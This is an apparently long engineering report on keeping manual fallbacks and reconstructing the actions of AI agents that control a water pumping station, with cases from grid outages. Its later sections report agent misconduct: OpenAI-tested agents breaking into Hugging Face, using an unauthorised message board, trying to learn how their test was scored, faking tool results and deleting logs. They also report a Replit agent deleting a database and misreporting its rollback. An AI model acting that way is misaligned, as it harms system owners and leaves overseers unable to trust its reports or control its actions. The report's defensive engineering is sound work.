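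Asking people to supervise the automation does not solve the problem. In experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The supervisor also cannot check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

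Her most worrying point for a company planning its fallback is that the first people to supervise an automated plant often learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that training. Takeovers may go well for years, but the company can lose its manual fallback as the first group retires, even if its procedures and switches stay the same.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, training them on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the fewest chances to learn on the job. Operators at one automated plant she knew of seem to have felt the need for practice themselves, since managers had to attend the night shift to stop them from switching the process to manual.

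*Ironies of Automation* is a short review and contains no experiment of its own. It gives no rate at which skills fade, so a utility cannot use it to decide whether its technician should practise weekly or yearly. The studies it cites found mixed results from automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot did better in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision and had to check the computer as well. The paper gives good reason to expect skills to decline, but a company has to measure its own staff to learn how far they have declined. A later journal article, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, makes the related point that taking operators out of the running of a system does not eliminate human error.

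### August 2003: the alarms that stopped

Skilled people with working equipment can still fail to act when their alarm software fails, as happened in Ohio before the blackout of 14 August 2003. The blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The alarm software did not use AI.

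Three high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, went out of service after touching trees. The control-room alarm was not working, so the operators did not know about the lines and "took no action" that might have contained the outage (investigators' early findings, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*). The Register (2004) reports that the final investigation listed the alarm's silent failure among the direct causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists others, including operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, so a working alarm alone might not have prevented the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) still concluded that the blackout was preventable.

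The operators received no new alarms after 14:14, but they took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the alarm software. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American body that oversees grid reliability, holds them partly responsible for not recognising the failure. It adds that they could have warned neighbouring systems to watch the Ohio grid more closely if they had known, although no specific procedure required them to warn the regional grid operator.

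Bainbridge would probably have expected the operators to miss it. Twenty years earlier, she had asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and had suggested "alarms on alarms" where people must spot a rare event quickly. Her explanation supports having the alarm software send a heartbeat signal to an independent watchdog. This would have warned the operators of a possible failure within seconds, so it is a more useful remedy than telling staff to be more suspicious of silence.

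A similar delay would use up the station's whole margin. Suppose the agent and its alarms fail at the same time, while the pump is off and the tank is full, and the staff notice after 90 minutes. The technician needs another 90 minutes to arrive. By then the tank holds 180 m³, the last hour of supply.

More automation makes this kind of ignorance more likely. As Bainbridge notes, an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. If a pipe at the station starts to leak, a capable agent may pump for longer each day, and the tank level will look normal. The utility should therefore track how long the pump runs as well as how full the tank is.

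### December 2015: crews in trucks

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, staff at a regional power company in Ukraine saw cursors moving across their screens and opening circuit breakers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Intruders attacked three companies within 30 minutes and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Neither the intruders nor the companies used AI in the incident. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff, describes human attackers working remotely through the companies' own control software.

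The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that they changed passwords so that operators could not log back in. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with fake calls. They also corrupted the converters that passed commands from the control rooms to the substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) explains that, with the converters corrupted, even a fully repaired workstation could not have closed the breakers again.

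Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. According to E&E News, this was possible because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, credit operators who "still knew how to run things manually" and were used to lightning strikes and broken equipment. In the table's terms, the companies had people in reach, local controls and practice, but their independent instruments were poor. At one control centre the intruders cut the backup power, and the operators could no longer see the state of the network.

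The response would also have been harder in a deep frost or across a much larger area. Sobczak and Behr note that the weather was unusually mild for December, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage as small for the national power system.

The companies then had to run the substations by hand, and according to Idaho National Laboratory they were still doing so more than two months later. Lee and Conway say the companies lacked automation for almost a year, and think people are wrong to call the six-hour restoration a defensive success. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses, but the laboratory's account supports his main point. A manual fallback may therefore have to last for months.

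At the station, the technician could refill the tank from 180 to 720 m³ in 90 minutes. The town would then take three hours to draw it down again, exactly as long as the technician's drive home and back. Staffing the station around the clock instead would take 4.2 full-time workers (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), before holidays or sick leave. A utility with 50 such stations would need 210 people, who have other jobs today.

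### Should utilities keep the old switches?

The Ukrainian fallback to manual control would not work after an upgrade that removed the manual controls, or after a long period in which nobody used them. American utilities have argued since the attack about whether they could still run manually. E&E News quotes Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, saying that the industry could because "we used to do it", though that describes an earlier workforce. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, cautioned that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread over several states.

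The specialists Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman wanted to put people and non-programmable backup controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. A US Senate bill would have provided $11.5 million to study such equipment. Ukraine's experience partly inspired the bill, according to *Heinrich Renews Push to Protect Energy Grid From Cyber Attacks*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code.

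Thomas is right that a hand switch does nothing to keep an intruder out. But the Ukrainian companies had firewalls, antivirus software and access controls, according to Lee and Conway, and they needed the switches once these had failed. Edwards's objection is more serious, because employing enough people to use the switches across several states costs much more than keeping switches that already exist. It supports keeping manual controls where a few crews can reach the most important sites.

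Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes a plan by US utilities to run the grid without its digital systems, which includes keeping the "pistol grip handles" that open and close circuits at a substation. The article relays the views of an executive at the utilities' trade association and gives no figures on how many substations still have the handles or how many staff have used them. Some later evidence comes from Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* reports that some observers credit the grid's resilience against cyberattacks partly to operators' skilled use of manual override controls when they lacked a full view of their systems.

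CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. Halting the agent at the station would not be enough in that case, because the PLC might reopen a valve the technician had just closed. The technician needs a switch that physically disconnects the PLC from the pump and valve. Attacks have also become faster, while driving to a substation still takes as long as it did. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack took 20 people about 45 minutes, and that by 2016 the same group had written software that could do the work in 45 seconds.

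### When the model disappears

An AI controller can also stop because its supplier withdraws it. Many companies use hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, although the order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

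Customers had almost no notice. Anthropic said that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that it had to "abruptly disable" the models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it had done so, so the announcement came less than seven hours after the order. How long the interruption lasted is less clear. The UK's AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 about six weeks later, in late July, but a government tester may have regained access at a different time from ordinary customers.

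At the station, such a withdrawal would trigger the watchdog, as any other loss of the model's output would, and the PLC would take over. But nobody at the utility could repair the fault, and every station that uses the model would lose it at once.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who used a suspended model to summarise alarms could have switched to another that evening. Switching is riskier for an agent that commands equipment, because models can behave very differently inside the same software, as Khan's tests of approval pauses showed. A utility could prepare by testing its agent with a second model, preferably from another supplier, since an order or a bankruptcy can remove everything one company offers. Running a model on its own computers would remove the dependence on a remote service, but the utility would have to buy and maintain the hardware.

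### Processes too fast or too complex for people

Some engineers would argue that many modern processes should fall back to a conventional controller, as in the Simplex architecture, rather than to manual control. They are clearly right about fast faults. The Iberian grid collapsed in 32 seconds, too quickly for operators to act by hand.

Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. Where the plant can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For failures between these two cases, automatic devices can take the first few actions and a well-practised operator can do the rest. The station's overflow falls in this middle range, but with nobody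 on site the automatic devices have to do everything.

A conventional controller can also handle a long interruption better than people can. The PLC could keep the tank between its marks throughout a six-week suspension, while a crew working by hand would be exhausted within days.

People are still needed, however. In Ukraine the attackers took over conventional controls, and a company whose only fallback was another program on the same network might have had no fallback left. A PLC also handles only the situations its programmer foresaw. If somebody reports a chemical smell from the tank, the PLC will keep supplying the town until a person stops it. The station therefore needs the float switch for the first minute, the PLC for the following weeks, and a technician for when the PLC fails or its program no longer fits the situation.

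Complexity is a harder problem than speed. Suppose one agent coordinates all 50 of the utility's stations, moving water between towns so that each tank can run nearly empty. A technician or a PLC couldn't reproduce that schedule, but either could follow a cruder plan in which every station keeps its own tank full. This plan costs more in electricity but needs no coordination. It works only while each town has a large enough tank. If the utility demolishes its spare tanks because the agent can manage without them, it will have no simpler way to run the system.

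## How can an agent's actions be reconstructed and replayed?

Once the station is running without the agent, the utility has to find out what the agent did before deciding whether to let it control the pump again. Suppose the agent starts the pump when the tank has only 6 m³ of space left. Thirty seconds later, with 3 m³ left, the PLC takes control and stops the pump. No water spills, but the utility still needs to know why the agent started the pump when the tank was nearly full.

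### Playback, re-execution and simulation

In this case, playback of the log shows that the agent received a level reading of 540 m³ when the tank held 720 m³, because the reading was half an hour old. The action gate approved the command because it had the same outdated reading.

Engineers use re-execution to test why the agent acted as it did. They rerun the agent on the recorded inputs with one changed, such as the level reading, and check whether its decision changes.

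Simulation estimates what a different action, or a further fault, would have done to the plant. For example, the utility may ask whether the tank would have overflowed if the pump's breaker had stuck and the PLC could use only the inlet valve. At the town's usual demand, the tank would gain 2.5 m³ in the 25 seconds before the valve is shut, which fits in the remaining 3 m³ of space. At night, when the town uses only 0.02 m³/s, the tank would gain 3.25 m³ and spill 0.25 m³. The answer therefore depends on the town's demand at that moment, which nobody can work out later unless the station recorded it.

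Playback needs only the records. Re-execution also needs the agent, with the same model, software and settings. Simulation needs a model of the plant but often doesn't need the agent.

### What the log should contain

| Record | Example from the station | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor values as the agent received them | 540 m³, measured 30 minutes earlier | The station's own records show 720 m³, and the agent's decision looks senseless |
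| Prompts and retrieved data | The operator's instructions and the demand forecast | Re-execution asks the model a different question |
| Model and software versions | The exact model release and the version of the gate's rules | Re-execution tests a different system |
| Sampling settings | The amount of randomness allowed in the model's answers | Nobody can tell whether a different answer is surprising |
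| Tool calls and replies | "Start pump", followed by "accepted" | Playback shows the agent's plans but not its requests |
| Approvals and refusals | The gate's decision and the reading behind it | Nobody can tell who or what allowed the action |
| Actuator feedback | Motor current, valve position and flow | A command looks the same whether or not it worked |
| Clock readings | The difference between the control centre's clock and the PLC's | Events may appear in the wrong order |

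Actuator feedback matters because a reply can get lost. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes a request that succeeds although the confirmation never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the request had failed. A better model could guess which had happened but could not know. If the log contains only what the agent saw, an investigator cannot know either, but a flow meter at the station would show whether the request had succeeded.

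The log should also identify which component produced each output. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An investigator who assumed every answer came from an agent would look for the error in the wrong place.

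Recording only the minutes before a failure would often miss its cause. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. That error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of these runs no agent acted on that evidence. An AI model did the tracing, so these percentages are less certain than the count of 26, which came from a simple text search.

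### A two-second clock error

The control centre and the station each stamp events with their own clock. Suppose the PLC's clock is two seconds slow.

| Event | Recorded by | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the level reading | Control centre | 14:10:04 | 14:10:04 |
| The agent sends "start pump" | Control centre | 14:10:06 | 14:10:06 |
| The pump starts | PLC | 14:10:07 | 14:10:05 |
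| The flow reaches 0.15 m³/s | PLC | 14:10:09 | 14:10:07 |

An investigator who sorts the log by time will see the pump start one second before the agent sends the start command. The investigator would naturally conclude that the PLC or the breaker is faulty and that the agent's command was redundant. The utility might then replace a working breaker and put the agent back in control.

Synchronising the clocks reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each clock can be wrong by up to 0.1 seconds, investigators can be sure of the order of two events only when their recorded times are more than 0.2 seconds apart. The station should therefore give every command a number, which the PLC records when it acts on the command. If the PLC records that it started the pump on command 4471, the command came first, whatever the clocks show. The control centre can also log the difference between the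 two clocks each time it contacts the station, so that investigators can correct the times later.

### Why a model can answer the same question differently

A language model may not repeat its decision on replay, even when the log is complete. One reason is that the software running the model is usually set to pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token.

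The model may also have changed, because a supplier can update a hosted model without changing its name. The log should therefore record the exact release if the supplier reveals it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings the developer requested and those the software actually sent. It also warns against relying on a seed, the starting number for the random choices, because the same seed may not reproduce the output exactly on either a remote service or a local program.

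The third cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained how this affects language models. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The differences in the sums are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

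The company, which develops AI models, gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

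The engineers fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one, compared with 26 originally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second widely used server program adopted the method.

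Only whoever runs the server can apply the remedy, so a utility that rents a hosted model has to rely on its supplier. Results can still differ between hardware types or software versions. Repeatability also doesn't show that an action was correct, since a model can wrongly start the pump every time.

### Replaying recorded answers

An investigator can replay an agent's run exactly by using the model's saved answers instead of running the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this. It records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. During a full replay, the agent's ordinary code runs again, but every call returns the saved output.

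Chawla and Koul tested the tool on six small incidents, such as an oversized refund and the deletion of a live file. All twenty replays of the set matched the recordings and made no calls to a model. Recording added about 23 microseconds per call and at most 1.44 KB of storage. With a real model running on a laptop, the average call took 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within normal variation.

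In all six incidents, simple programs that give the same output every time stood in for the models. The perfect match therefore shows that the playback mechanism works, but not that it can reproduce a run on a busy commercial service. The tool also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, and Khan found that actions got past an approval pause when calls ran that way.

Full playback returns the saved result of every call, so it cannot show whether the model would make the same choice again or whether a repair would have helped. A replay of the station's incident would still show the pump starting even after engineers had fixed the gate. Chronicle therefore lets engineers run selected parts live. They can keep the model's recorded request to start the pump, run the new gate, and check that it blocks the request.

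In one of the six incidents, an agent misread a request worth about $1,000 and sold 1,000 shares for about $190,000. When the recorded request was replayed against a corrected tool, the tool blocked the sale. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see how many the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. A full playback caught none. Most of the other changes didn't affect the result for the recorded input, since a single incident tests only one situation.

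### When a re-run only appears to match

The rest of an agent's software can still behave differently from run to run after the model is removed. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the code that agents had written in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and music. The replays did not call a model. Liu and Lu counted a replay as faithful if, twice in a row, it printed the same text, made the same database changes and received the same verdict from AppWorld's checker.

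With the original settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the software's random-number generator before every step, 68 passed. Most of the difference was harmless, since 25 runs had stopped matching because a login token showed a different expiry time. Liu and Lu let those runs continue, and 24 ended with the right databases and verdict. They could not determine the result of the other run.

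Four other runs printed exactly the right text and received the right verdict but left different data behind. In another case, two replays passed every check, but their random-number generators were in different states, so the same password-reset request then stored different data in each while showing the same response on the screen.

A utility should therefore decide what must match for a re-execution to count as faithful. For the station, this should include the tank's target level, the pump and valve positions, and any queued commands, not just the message on the operator's screen.

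### Finding the cause by changing one step

Because a model's answers vary, a single re-run is weak evidence of why the agent acted. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead changes one step, runs the agent forward many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose the engineers re-run the agent 100 times with the old reading of 540 m³, and it starts the pump in 96 runs. They then re-run it 100 times with the true level of 720 m³, and it starts the pump in 2. The old reading is very probably the cause, and the check that should have rejected it needs repair. If the agent had still started the pump in 60 of the second 100 runs, the problem would be its judgement, and fixing the reading would not solve it.

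A changed step can also make the agent request something the log does not contain, such as tomorrow's weather. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that recorded replies cannot answer such a request, so engineers need a rule for it in advance. The replay can stop, or a simulator can supply the answer.

When a replay runs forward from an early step, the agent also makes all its later decisions again, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because a later, decisive one came out differently. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. This method found the cause in artificial tests where he had planted it himself. When a failure required two mistakes together, a second method divided the responsibility almost equally between them, at 0.44 and 0.45. Shah used imitation tools throughout, so there is no evidence from a physical plant for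 either method.

### METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The most detailed public reconstruction is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

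The investigators' two main records were a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The copy of the board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

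The investigators also measured how complete their records were. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later provided a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93, and believe that agents in the set wrote nearly all of the other seven. A utility could test its own log in the same way, by picking 100 pump starts from the flow meter's record and looking for the command behind each.

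The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from points where an agent had seen the current time, assuming that the steps in between were evenly spaced. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tended to be close together, so the errors are probably larger where they are further apart. The method is accurate enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but too inaccurate for the station's 60-second emergency.

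At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool results that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler fakes. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but could not be sure, because agents had gained administrator access to the underlying systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Evidence is safer if someone copies it as soon as the agents have stopped.

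OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they could not query it or re-run it with a changed task to test what had caused the behaviour. Deactivating and encrypting a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but an organisation that does so needs a secure way to run it again for an investigation.

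The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts missed data, reported differences that did not exist and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. METR is not confident that it would have noticed if they had lied. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this kind of analysis, so it is a good estimate rather than an exact count.

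### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

Many agents in the Hugging Face case edited or deleted the logs they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them. At the station, the gate and the PLC should likewise write the log and send it to a machine where the agent has no account. The gate's and the PLC's accounts on that machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

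Engineers can also make changes to old log entries detectable by including in each new entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the utility should regularly store a copy of the latest one with an outside organisation.

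*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that combines such a log with digital signatures and trusted timestamps. The signature shows who sealed a record and that nobody has changed it since. The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. The recorder's checking program can report that a record is intact but not trusted, for instance because nobody can vouch for the signer. The developer wrote the report, which contains no new measurements, so it is better evidence of the design than of how well the recorder works.

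None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. If the level gauge sends a false reading, the log will preserve it. The faked results in METR's transcripts were a problem of this kind. An investigator can detect false entries by comparing independent records. If the agent's transcript shows that the pump stopped at 14:10 and the flow meter shows water moving until 14:30, at least one of them is wrong.

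NovaFabric fails open by default, so if the recorder breaks, the agent carries on unrecorded. That is reasonable for a writing assistant. At the station, the gate should reject the agent's commands if it cannot record them, and the PLC should take over the filling. The town then still gets water, and the agent cannot act without leaving a record.

### Storage and privacy

Sensor readings take little space, but a language model's prompts can be long. Suppose the station's agent calls its model every five seconds with 80 KB of instructions, history and data. The log grows by:

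17,280 calls × 80 KB ≈ 1.4 GB a day, or about 500 GB a year.

For 50 stations, that is 25 TB a year. Much of each prompt repeats the one before, so the utility can save the unchanged text once and refer to it by its fingerprint. It can also discard the full prompts from uneventful days after a few months, if the law allows, and keep the commands and readings longer.

A complete log is also a risk, because it may contain passwords, staff names, customers' details and a precise description of how to operate the plant. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves anything, which is safer than cleaning the log later. But re-execution may give a different answer if parts of the prompt are missing. The utility could keep passwords out of the prompts and store the other sensitive text in an encrypted copy that two people must agree to open.

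### The agent's own explanation

When engineers ask the agent why it started the pump, the model writes a new, plausible answer from whatever record it receives. That answer may not describe what determined the original decision. If the agent says it started the pump because electricity was cheap, the engineers can re-execute the decision several times with a different price. If it still starts the pump just as often, the price was probably not the reason.

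Reasoning that the agent wrote at the time is more useful. METR's investigators used it to show that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. This reasoning still isn't a reliable account of motive, because a model can leave out or misstate what influenced it. Text that an agent writes for other people deserves even less trust. METR found that some agents had attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes.

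Asking a different model to find the fault doesn't solve the problem either. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14 per cent of the time. An explanation from either model can suggest what to test, but the evidence has to come from the log and the re-executions.

### Keeping re-execution away from the pump

When investigators re-run an agent, it will try to act again. If its "start pump" command reaches the real station, the command could cause the overflow that the PLC prevented. Khan found that agents repeated actions when they resumed a halted run. Re-execution carries a similar danger, but it may take place months later, when nobody at the station expects a command.

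Re-execution must have no connection to live equipment. Liu and Lu ran their replays on isolated systems with the network switched off and the recorded inputs protected from change. Chawla and Koul advise developers to point any destructive tool at a sandbox, a separate environment where it can't do harm. For the station, this means a spare PLC connected to a simulated tank. The test system should have its own passwords, which the real PLC rejects, and no network route to the station.

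A "test mode" setting in the agent's software is not enough, because one wrong configuration value would reconnect the agent to the pump. Before each session, the engineers should also try to reach the real PLC from the test system and confirm that they can't. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

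## How is service restored after a fault or a compromise?

A town needs water before engineers can finish replaying an agent's decisions. The crew therefore restores service in an order that protects the evidence and leaves the agent's return until last:

1. Stabilise the process, by hand or with a conventional controller.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or reinstalls a machine.
3. Find the last known-good state of the software, settings and data.
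4. Compare the restored records with the physical plant.
5. Reverse or repair what the fault changed, and compensate for the rest.
6. Return authority to the agent in stages, with a test at each one.

The first two steps can conflict. Restarting a control computer may bring the displays back within minutes, but it erases the computer's working memory, including queued commands and open connections. If the tank is full, the crew has time to copy that memory first. If the tank is nearly empty, the technician can start the pump from its local switch without restarting the computer. ASD's ACSC also advises organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

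In the third step, the crew should test every backup rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a user's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, yet he recovered the data. "The rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database. Replit's chief executive later announced better rollback and an automatic separation between test and live databases. An agent could also report a damaged backup as sound. Restoring a copy on a separate machine would expose either error.

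### Restoring the software does not move the water

Suppose the tank is half full at 13:00, with 360 m³. The agent saves a checkpoint, a copy of its memory and plans, and then runs the pump for an hour. The tank gains:

3,600 s × 0.10 m³/s = 360 m³.

At 14:00 the tank holds 720 m³ and the agent's computer crashes. The PLC stops the pump, and a technician restores the 13:00 checkpoint. The restored agent's memory still records the tank as half full, and its next step is to run the pump for an hour. The tank has room for only 6 m³ more, so it would overflow after 60 seconds, and running the pump for the full hour would spill 354 m³.

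The action gate or the float switch should prevent this, but a recovery plan should not depend on these final safeguards. Someone has to compare the agent's restored records with the actual state of the plant before the agent runs again.

| Item | Restored record | What the crew finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 360 m³ | 720 m³ on the mechanical gauge | Enter the measured level |
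| Inlet valve | Open | Shut by the PLC | Leave it shut and correct the record |
| Target level in the PLC | 650 m³ | 740 m³, above the rim | Reset it and find out who or what changed it |
| Command queue | Empty | One "start pump" in the radio gateway | Copy the command as evidence, then delete it |
| Agent's authority | May run the pump | An operator withdrew permission at 14:05 | Keep it withdrawn |

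A fresh level reading would correct only the first row, and the withdrawn permission in the last row is the easiest to miss.

Restoring the agent may bring back the cause of the failure. According to the AI-assisted tracing by Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

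In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent would have left the account with the wrong name, and nothing would have stopped the agent from making the same choice again.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

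Wang sorts an agent's operations into four classes, which also fit the station.

| Class | Example at the station | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading the level | Nothing to undo; the agent can repeat it |
| Reversible | Raising the target level | Restore the old value |
| Compensable | Filling the tank above its operating limit | Drain the excess |
| Irreversible | Flooding a neighbour's cellar | Repair the damage and pay for it |

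An action can move down the table over time. A target of 740 m³ is reversible until the PLC starts to fill towards it, compensable until the water reaches the rim, and irreversible once the water runs into the neighbour's cellar. The class therefore depends on both the command and how soon somebody notices the problem. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying agents' actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match.

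Compensation can itself waste resources and cause harm. Draining the tank from 720 to 700 m³ wastes 20 m³ of treated water, and the chlorine in it could kill fish if the drain leads to a stream. The drain command should therefore pass through the action gate like any other command, and the gate must accept partial repairs, as SiLR's does.

### Idempotency keys, release logs and sagas

If the reply to a successful "raise the target by 50 m³" command is lost and the agent sends the command again, the target rises twice. Programmers prevent this with an idempotency key, a label like SoundGate's that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. The PLC saves the key "refill 212, step 1" with its reply. When a command with the same key arrives, the PLC sends the saved reply and changes nothing.

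Even commands that give a final value, such as "set the target to 600 m³", need a key. Without one, a repeated command would override an operator's later decision to lower the target to 500 m³. The PLC also has to store keys for longer than the age of any checkpoint the crew might restore. If it deletes them after a day and the crew restores a two-day-old checkpoint, the PLC will treat the old commands as new.

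A release log covers the same gap from the sender's side. The gate writes one entry before it releases a command and a second when the plant confirms the result. After a restore, the crew uses this log instead of the agent's memory to determine what has already happened. If an entry has no confirmation, the crew can check the flow meter or the valve.

Wang tested such protections with three language models, changing only the tools' interface while keeping the task and the failure the same. Protections against repeated and outdated actions cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50 points. Letting the agent check the real outcome reduced incorrect final reports by 27.8 points. Wang caused every failure deliberately, so the results are evidence that the protections work when something goes wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

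Keys and logs deal with single commands. For tasks with several steps, database engineers developed the saga, a sequence in which each step is paired with another that offsets its effects. If a step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

| Order | Step | Offsetting step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 300 m³ from the regional supplier | Cancel the reservation |
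| 2 | Open the inlet valve | Shut the inlet valve |
| 3 | Start the pump | Stop the pump |

Suppose the pump develops a fault after ten minutes. The software undoes its steps in reverse order: it stops the pump, shuts the valve and cancels the reservation. This order happens to match the station's normal stopping sequence. The pump has already delivered 600 s × 0.15 m³/s = 90 m³, so the utility can cancel only the remaining 210 m³.

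Halfway states matter more in a plant than in a database. Between the first two offsetting steps, the valve is open and the pump is off, so water runs back out of the tank. The designer has to check that each halfway state is safe for as long as it might last, even if the valve jams and the next step never finishes. A step that can't be offset, such as sending water from a new source to the town, should come last, after every step that could fail has succeeded.

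### When a restored agent repeats a payment

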